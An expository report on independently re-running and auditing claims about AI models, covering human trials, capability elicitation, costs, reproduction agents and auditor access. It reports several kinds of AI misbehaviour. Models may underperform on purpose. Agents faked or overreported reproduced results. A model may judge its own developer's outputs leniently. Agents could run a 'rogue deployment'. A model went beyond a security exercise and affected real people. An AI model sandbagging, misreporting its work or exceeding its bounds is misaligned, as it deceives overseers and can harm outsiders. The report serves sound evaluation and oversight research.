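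| Kind of claim | Obstacle to a re-run | Nearest available check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on people, measured in a trial | The participants have already done the tasks | Replication with new participants |
| Success in the developer's own work | The work happened once, on private systems | Inspection of the raw records |
| Score of an unreleased or retired model | Outsiders cannot run the model | Outside testing while the model is available, then inspection of saved outputs |
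| Score on a hazardous test | Publishing the questions could help someone do harm | Observation of the test by a vetted outsider |
| Inability | Failures do not rule out a later success | A new attempt by people who want the model to succeed |
| Overall judgement | Experts have to weigh unlike pieces of evidence | A second opinion based on the same evidence |

### Trials with human participants

A high score on a biology exam does not show whether a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants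 could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI access did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI access more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to about a quarter. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap (p = 0.059).

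Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Both actual rates were far lower, which left too few successes to compare. Under the same planning assumptions, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people in each group, so a replication of the original size would probably be just as inconclusive.

Outsiders can re-run some parts of the trial. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before it began and published their statistical code. They also assigned participants to groups using numbers from a public random source, drawn at times they had fixed in advance. Someone with the list of participants could repeat the draw and confirm that nobody had steered the more able people into one group.

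Repeating the laboratory work requires new participants, because the original ones have had eight weeks of practice. It may also require new models. The available models changed even during the trial, as participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. A team that repeats the trial with current models will learn something more useful for policy, but a different result would not show that the 2025 figures were wrong.

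*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, since these tasks were done entirely on a computer and required no laboratory work such as keeping cells alive. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. An outsider with the questions and the same models could re-run the model-only part of the study without recruiting anyone.

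### Success in the developer's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

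Nobody can repeat the work the agents did in October, because the tasks came from that month's experiments and code, and the agents worked on systems that only OpenAI has.

OpenAI explained how it produces such figures in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report uses the same method, the number of tasks left out determines how far the reported rate could be from the true one. Suppose researchers delegated 1,000 tasks and the classifier reached a verdict on 600, of which the agents had completed 276, or 46%, unaided. The true rate for all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

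The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall rate from about 36% to 47%, even if the agents did not improve.

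To check the 46%, an outsider would need these records:

- a log of every task delegated in March and October, including abandoned ones, with the researcher's instructions and the model version
- full transcripts that show each time a person stepped in
- the code or experimental results, and whether the researchers went on to use them
- the classifier's instructions and all its verdicts, including the uncertain ones
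- the estimates of human time, with some tasks for which OpenAI knows how long a person really took
- the type of each task, so that the outsider can recalculate October's rate with March's mix

The outsider could estimate the success rate from a random sample of 400 tasks instead of reading the complete log. The standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 46% from 35%. The outsider has to draw the sample, because a developer could choose 400 flattering transcripts.

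Companies have let outsiders see comparable records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis from what remains.

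A controlled experiment that gives everyone the same task does not need private records. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave researchers eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Another team could replicate this with its own participants. A replication would not confirm OpenAI's 46%, because the experiment covers a single task and compares two models rather than counting successes. But the experiment is better evidence that a newer model saves researchers time, because they could not choose tasks that suited the model.

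### Models and questions that outsiders cannot get

OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics papers came from an internal model that nobody outside the company could use, so outsiders could not give it a new problem. They can still check the proofs, some of them by machine, which can catch mistakes. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's revision history lists three manuscripts withdrawn the day after publication because of a sign error, and fourteen more revised that day.

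Outsiders can check a claim about an internal model only if the company gives them access while the model exists. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes such access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded from this work that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Readers cannot repeat METR's tests, but they no longer have to rely only on the companies' own accounts of these models.

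Developers can also withdraw released models. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after launch. Unless OpenAI restores access, an outsider who doubts one of the model's earlier scores can examine only saved outputs. A developer could prevent this by archiving each snapshot it publishes scores for, along with the harness, and letting testers run it on request. Storage costs little compared with training, but someone has to keep the old software working.

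The questions in a hazardous test may be unavailable even when the model is available. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by the models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge. Its creators don't publish the questions, because good answers could help someone work with dangerous viruses. A vetted outsider could observe a run instead. Before the run, the observer would record the hashes of the weights and the question set and pick some questions at random. The observer would then watch the harness run those questions, compare a few answers with the grader's verdicts, and publish only the score.

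An observed run is close to a re-run if the observer controls the sample and can read the transcripts. An observed run adds very little if the developer prepares everything and the observer sees only the final number.

### What a model cannot do

A model can do a task if it succeeds with at least one combination of prompt, tools, settings and further training, so a claim that it cannot is true only if it fails with all of them. No number of failures can prove such a claim, but a single genuine success refutes it, though someone should first rule out a lucky guess or a faulty grader.

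Bot Mutiny gives a recent example from METR's work at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet do major work on the core stages of training a model without human help. One clear case of AI doing so would overturn this finding, and some researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

Repeating the same test does narrow things down, but less than people might expect. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

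1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. At a success rate of 0.3%, someone who makes another 1,000 attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a computer break-in, where failed attempts may cost an attacker almost nothing, that is not reassuring.

The limit also holds only under the conditions of the test. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two API settings. One retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. Testers who repeated the run without those settings would not have seen the improvement, however many times they ran it.

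A model might also fail on purpose, either because it recognises the test or because someone trained it to. If it does so consistently, every re-run will produce the same low score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists this among the reasons for active elicitation, which can bring out an ability that a model has been adjusted to conceal. One way to attempt this is to train the model further on similar tasks, but outsiders can do so only if they have the weights or the developer offers such training as a service.

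The Google DeepMind paper suggests that elicitation should aim for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It concedes that a model's result can always be improved in some way, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Evidence of effort can't prove that a model lacks a capability, but it can support a narrower claim, such as "a team of five specialists failed in 200 hours, with $50,000 of computing and the safeguards switched off".

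The way a model's score changes as testers try to raise it is more informative than the final score. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has a warning level of 50%. One model scores 4% at first, 9% with better tools, 11% after weeks of work on the prompts and 12% after further training. Another scores 4%, 15%, 28% and 41% at the same stages. Both stay below the warning level, but the second model's score rose 13 points at the last step, so it would be reckless to call that model incapable.

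A developer can also test its elicitation team by training a copy of a capable model to fail unless the prompt contains a password, then giving the team the copy without the password. If the team recovers the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in the real model is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. This evidence is still not conclusive, since the real model might conceal an ability in a way that is harder to undo.

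*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. Despite an apparent conflict, this is compatible with a view that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to the researcher Luca Righetti: a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti's argument works when the test is easier than the harmful act, as answering questions about biology is easier than helping a non-expert make a weapon. A model that can't do the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one. But failing the test doesn't establish that a model can't do the easier task if the tester made only a weak attempt to elicit the capability.

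### Judgements that the risk is low

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. An outsider with access could re-run the tests and recount the survey answers. But no calculation leads from this evidence to a risk rating of "very low", so two careful people could confirm all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion.

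The closest substitute for re-running a test is a second opinion from someone who has seen the same evidence. It is more useful when it covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion. METR (2026), for example, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Ideally, the second expert should write down an estimate before reading the developer's. Even then, agreement between the expert and the developer doesn't correct the flaws in a survey they both relied on.

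It helps if experts separate their calculations from their judgements. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Someone with the scores could repeat these calculations. METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, and someone with the same data could reasonably say 50%.

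Experts can also attach dated predictions to their judgements. Suppose one expert believes that AI causes most of the acceleration and another doubts it. If they predict different ranges for next year's benchmark scores, the actual scores will be evidence for one view over the other. METR did not publish forecasts for future models, so readers can't check its judgements this way.

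## What re-running costs and how far AI agents can do it

Even when outsiders can re-run a test, someone has to do the work and pay for it. Volunteers do most artifact evaluation. D'Elia and colleagues put the average size of the EuroSys committee at 64 members. In 2025 the committee had 98 members for 45 artifacts, each of which received about three reviews. At 6.5 hours per review, the average that Muttakin and colleagues needed for each ICSE package, those roughly 135 reviews would have taken almost 900 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Computing cost less. In 2022, EuroSys evaluators ran several artifacts on academic clouds, so the committee didn't have to pay for commercial ones.

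Re-running an AI test takes less labour but more money than evaluating a software engineering artifact. Someone has to set up the harness, but after that the main cost is the provider's charge for tokens.

### The bill for a leading model

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, one full run of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8. Costs per task are more useful for estimating a smaller re-run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $6.24 and 19 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis gives a cost of $10.85 per task for Claude Fable 5.1.

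Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra in Codex costs $7.09 per coding task. At that price, running the invented developer's 500 tasks once would cost about $3,500. Confirming a score within a narrow tolerance can cost far more. The table uses the earlier formula for an equivalence test, with 10% of outcomes differing between runs.

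| Tolerance | Tasks needed | Cost at $7.09 per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 340 | $2,400 |
| 3 points | 950 | $6,700 |
| 1 point | 8,600 | $61,000 |
| 0.1 points | 850,000 | $6 million |

This assumes that the developer has published its item-level results and that enough comparable tasks exist. If the report is unclear about the effort level used, an outsider may have to pay for runs at several levels to find the right one. On an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra cost from $0.82 per task at low effort to $3.26 at maximum effort.

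The price of reaching a given score is falling quickly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 points on its index for $0.04 per task. A chart on software developer Simon Willison's blog shows the later DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at 50 points for about $0.028, when models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. But someone who doubts a claim about GPT-6 Astra still has to pay that model's current price to check it.

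Agent tests are getting longer. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on one test of office work from 100 turns to 250. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged 103 turns per task at its top effort level, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8. Another of the firm's tests simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that this test cost $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5.

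GPT-6 Astra's cost per index task at maximum effort also rose, from $3.26 in September to $6.24 on version 5 of the index. Part of the increase may come from a change in how Artificial Analysis averages costs across tests.

### Who pays

Artificial Analysis' cost figures show how much the tests cost to run but not who pays. OpenAI helped pay for Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a test on which OpenAI reports its own scores.

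Academic projects depend on grants and donated computing. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers. It used a supercomputer funded by the US National Science Foundation and the State of Illinois, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, offered free computing credits to 750 participants in a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It had given out all the credits by 17 July.

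If these projects are typical, researchers without a large budget will mostly check cheap and open models, even though the scores of expensive closed models most need an outside check.

### Agents as artifact reviewers

AI agents could do some of the work. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ArtifactCopilot, an agent that takes a paper and its artifact and recommends ACM badges. It reads the documentation, installs the software, runs a representative part of the workflow, compares the output with the paper and tries the artifact on something new. After each stage, the system checks whether the logs support the agent's conclusion. Fixed rules then determine which badge to recommend based on the evidence.

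The agent may install missing packages or correct a file path. If it has to change the algorithm or the way the software produces results, the artifact can't earn a Functional or Reusable badge.

On 60 artifacts from recent software engineering conferences, ArtifactCopilot chose the same badge level as human reviewers 71% of the time. When it judged an artifact functional, it was right in almost 99% of cases, but it missed 29% of the artifacts that deserved that verdict. It gave the same answer in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. People also disagreed when two of the researchers tried a draft of the scoring rules on 24 other artifacts, agreeing on the final badge only 54% of the time. Agreement on the main set was much better after they clarified the rules.

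Each artifact cost about 12.5 cents in model fees. At that rate, all 45 EuroSys submissions from 2025 would cost less than $6, although systems artifacts may take more work and the figure excludes hardware and human checking. ArtifactCopilot also doesn't assess artifacts for the Results Reproduced badge, which matters most for a published score. *Artisan*, an agent described in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), comes closer to doing this. It writes scripts that regenerate a paper's tables and has helped uncover inconsistencies between papers and their artifacts.

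Wu and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from interpretation, such as deciding whether an output really supports a claim. This fits Treude and colleagues' view that AI systems are not yet reliable judges of scientific validity. Wu and colleagues therefore present the agent as a reviewer's assistant. In a small trial, eight researchers wrote 16 reviews with access to the agent's report and agreed with it in 15. The trial doesn't show whether they agreed because the reports were good or because they deferred to them.

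### Agents that reproduce results

Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents a harder task. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference, and picked one result from each to reproduce. They also set a tolerance and allowed up to 96 hours on an H100 chip. Each agent received the paper, the target result and links to anything the paper's researchers had released. It then had to install the software, plan the experiment, run it and report the outcome.

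The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. It reproduced 27% when it didn't have the weights and had to train the model itself. When the code was missing, which is close to what ACM calls replication, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate, at 15%. Across all four agents, the average cost was $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction.

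More compute would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to reimplement the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. No person had repeated these experiments on the same computers, so the cause could be the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper.

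Wang and colleagues dealt with that problem in their ReproBridge benchmark by using only results that people had already reproduced. It contains 1,029 results from 36 papers. Four agents, three from Anthropic and one from Google, worked from the original code and reproduced 76.4% of the results on average. This rate is much higher than in RECLAIM, but the tasks were known to be possible and the agents were probably stronger. Model fees were about $97 per paper for Claude Opus 5 and $11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, excluding the cost of graphics chips.

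Wang and colleagues then had Opus 5 prepare a better package for each paper, with repaired code, a working software environment, a launcher for each experiment and a guide that explained every decision. New agents given these packages succeeded 92.6% of the time. In one paper's original code, a bug gave 10,000 test images the same label. Gemini got an error measure of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the repaired version, close to the published 2.303. An outsider who ran only the original code might have concluded that the published number was false.

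Each package cost about $140 in model fees to prepare. For the three Claude models, later users would need between 8 and 13 rounds of re-runs to recover that through lower fees. The higher success rate is a better reason to prepare one. With the new package, 813 attempts succeeded that had failed with the original code, although 136 failed that had succeeded before. A package can also pass a wrong decision on to everyone who uses it.

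Both teams left out papers that depended on closed or paid models, so their results provide little evidence of how well an agent would re-run a test on a hosted model. For those tests, matching an undisclosed setting may be harder than installing the software.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* challenge shows why one agent's verdict on a paper is not enough. Hugging Face told agents to identify a paper's claims, try to reproduce them and publish a log. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

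### Results that only look reproduced

An agent that knows the target result can return the right number without running the experiment, by copying it from the paper or reading it from a results file that came with the code. If the invented developer published its item-level results, an agent could add up the 360 recorded passes and report 72% without calling the model, which would be a valid check of the developer's arithmetic but not a re-run.

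In RECLAIM, agents reported success in 128 runs, and the auditor, a separate language model, confirmed 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 overreported its successes, with 43 reported and 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported them, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent presented a number from the released files as its result.

Agents also make subtler substitutions. In one ReproBridge task, an agent had to measure how long a training epoch (one pass through the training data) took. It measured 32.5 seconds, projected the time for the full dataset, and reported the projected 206 seconds as a measurement. It had also edited the output files after the program finished. Both numbers fell within the accepted range, so comparing scores could not have exposed the substitution.

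All three teams therefore require evidence of a new run. ArtifactCopilot's rules give no credit for precomputed results. RECLAIM's auditor traces each number to the program that produced it and can recalculate it from the saved outputs. A copied number reduces the run's score to zero. ReproBridge's auditor compares timestamps and file hashes, and a second agent tries to refute each accusation before it counts.

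Better packages also reduced the problem. The main auditor rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matching results with the original code but 6 of 938 with the improved packages, presumably because an agent that can run the experiment has less reason to fake the result.

Anyone who uses an AI agent to re-run a test can withhold the published score until the run is over, since the agent needs only the tasks and settings to do the run. The agent also needs to save a full record, which is far from standard practice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

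### When a developer's model checks its own claims

Suppose Anthropic publishes a score for Claude, and an outsider uses Claude to repeat the test and judge the result. Claude's judgement might be biased towards Anthropic. Even without bias, if Anthropic's staff used Claude to write the original test harness, Claude might repeat mistakes from the original when it rebuilds the harness for the outsider.

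Data from Wang and colleagues give some idea of the first risk. The team had Claude and OpenAI's Codex audit the same results, all of which matched the published numbers. The table covers the runs with the original code.

| Agent that did the work | Matching results | Rejected by Codex | Rejected by Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
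| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

Claude rejected fewer results than Codex did for every agent, and the gap was especially large for other Claude models. It rejected 69% as many of Gemini's results as Codex did, but only 29% as many of the Claude models' results. Favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could Gemini's violations being easier to spot.

Two people checked 818 outcomes from eight of the papers and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had missed 8 of these and Claude 15. Each had wrongly rejected four valid results, so Codex didn't catch more simply by being harsher. Wang and colleagues don't break these figures down by which agent did the work, so the figures can't be used to test for favouritism.

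The obvious remedy is to use an auditor from another company. RECLAIM did this by having Claude Sonnet 5 judge four agents, none of them from Anthropic. A rival's model could be biased in the other direction, so a mixed panel is safer. Artificial Analysis now uses a rotating panel of models as judges in one of its tests. Different models can still make the same mistakes, so people need to check a random sample of the verdicts. In RECLAIM, three people scored all 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on which papers had been reproduced had an F1 score of 0.82 when compared with theirs. F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken confirmations, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

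Circularity matters least when no model judges the result. When outsiders used Claude Code to check Anthropic's Lean proofs, separate proof checkers determined whether the proofs were valid. A coding test can work in much the same way. If Claude sets up a re-run of a test of Claude and an ordinary program grades the 500 answers, the outsider mainly has to confirm that Claude used the right model, tasks and settings and did not change the grader. A person can do that by reading the configuration, comparing file hashes and checking a few dozen transcripts.

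## The access and independence that outside checkers need

Anyone with access can quickly read a configuration file or a few dozen transcripts, but for most leading models, the developer decides who gets access. How much access an outsider needs depends on the claim, and some claims can be checked with surprisingly little.

### Matching access to the claim

The table pairs claims that the invented developer might make with the least access that would let an outsider check each one.

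| Claim | Least access needed | Who has it today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our recorded answers add up to 72%" | Published outputs | Anyone, if the developer releases item-level results, which is rare |
| "Customers get about 72% from the model we sell" | Public interface | Anyone who can pay |
| "This snapshot scored 72% with these settings" | Fixed snapshot and full settings | Anyone, for well-documented open models; otherwise testers the developer chooses |
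| "The model can't break into a well-defended network, even if its safeguards fail" | Model without safeguards | A few vetted testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute |
| "The model also gets 72% on private questions that we never saw" | Weights in an enclave or on site | Anyone, for open models; for a closed one, the two evaluators in the Gemini pilot |
| "The test questions were not in our training data" | Training records | The developer's staff; the public, for the few models with open training data |
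| "Our agents finish half of the tasks our researchers give them" | Internal logs and staff | METR, at Anthropic |

One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. An outsider with every internal log still can't re-run the coding test without the model, and a tester who has the model but no training records can only look for indirect signs of contamination. A developer could give everyone the kinds of access in the first three rows by publishing its item-level results, settings and harness, and by continuing to sell access to the model snapshot.

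The fourth row matters because safeguards can hide a model's abilities, as they did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards applied to models on general release.

Preparing internal logs for an outside checker can reveal problems before the checker reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during a security test. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as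 serious.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors assume less and check more. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What readers still take on trust | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements, including that it has described all relevant systems | $300,000–600,000 |
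| 2, moderate | Months at least | That the parts the auditors sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, the hardware is genuine and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

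At level 1, auditors study one system through an API. They can try several versions, switch off some safety filters, and read a limited amount of internal material. They will probably notice a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but they can miss one that takes skill to elicit.

Level 2 comes closest to what independent re-running of capability tests needs. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. They also compare the audited model with the one customers use, inspect records of how the company used its computing power, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose cherry-picked results, which a re-run of a published score can't do.

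However, auditors who repeat only a sample of tests can miss misreported results. Suppose the invented developer ran 20 internal tests and misreported two. Auditors who repeat five tests chosen at random have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two, and repeating ten raises the chance to 76%.

At level 3, the auditors may examine any system or decision and follow training runs as they happen. Level 4 auditors assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. They use methods such as unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision level 4 for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

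In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of existing practice, and only some very recent outside assessments had reached it. Most relied on public information and products. When developers gave assessors more, they did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Level 2 still needed agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, which the researchers thought possible by the middle of the year.

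The two highest levels lack both working tools and organisations to use them. To rule out a hidden training run, for example, auditors need a complete record of what a company's chips have been doing, in a form the company can't falsify. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An audit can also be correct and still mislead if it covers too little of the company. For example, a company may control its flagship product well but not an internal model with broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work at organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. That is a reason to read the cost estimates carefully, although the paper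 openly states what the cheaper levels of audit can't detect.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received redacted and unredacted versions of the company's draft, along with other material. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read these models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report.

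Two later reviews concern Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), covers the risk that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had more access than the public did, but much less than an embedded evaluator would have.

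Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk.

The unpublished material contained examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

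The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), was based on much deeper access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

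Readers can see less of the evidence behind METR's deeper work than behind its lightweight review. For the lightweight review in October, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, but it redacted nothing. The November review accompanied a heavily redacted assessment of research acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also states that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain how to read it. Readers can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted that evidence differently.

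Access can also help outside checkers find plain mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it compared the company's summary of a staff survey with the underlying answers and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but the survey had only 16 respondents, so one answer made up about 6% of the total.

By Brundage and colleagues' standard, METR's autumn work had several elements of a level 2 audit, such as interviews, internal records and weeks of work on site. But it concentrated on one area of risk, so it was not a level 2 audit of the whole company.

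### Why developers limit access

Developers have four main reasons to hold things back.

Outside access creates a security risk, because every person or computer that can reach a model's weights is another route by which someone could steal them. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, using monitored computers, or letting only part of the team see the most sensitive files. Secure enclaves could protect the weights during tests.

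Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can't forget what it has learned. If one evaluator works for several competitors, as METR did in its pilot, each company may worry that its methods will influence advice to the others. Anthropic describes its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions can have a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has reason not to help slower companies catch up. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for a particular redaction.

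Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that information about its safety work could help malicious actors. Running tests can also be dangerous. When the UK institute tested Mythos 5, it gave the model a security exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts occurred in tests built by an outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Outsiders who want models without safeguards need containment at least as good as the developer's.

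Finally, outside checks take time. A level 2 audit lasts months, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. If every new model had to wait for a full audit, it could be delayed for longer than it would remain the company's best. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as who approves a release, once or twice a year, and doing shorter reviews when a company trains or launches a model.

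These reasons justify keeping weights, hazardous questions and some training methods private. But they are weak reasons to leave out the number of attempts, the token limit or the share of tasks a fallback model completed, because publishing those details would not help a thief or noticeably delay a launch.

### Who pays the checker and who can stop it

A conference appoints its artifact reviewers, sets the deadline and awards the badges. Authors do not pay the reviewers and can't stop them from refusing a badge. Authors have some power, since they choose whether to submit an artifact and sometimes lend the reviewers a machine. But they can't punish a harsh reviewer by denying them work the next year, and anonymity makes it hard to identify that reviewer.

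An evaluator of a closed AI model may depend on the developer for access to the model, computing power, a starting date and permission to publish, and in some cases for income. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer has a reason to stay on good terms, because the developer can invite someone else next time.

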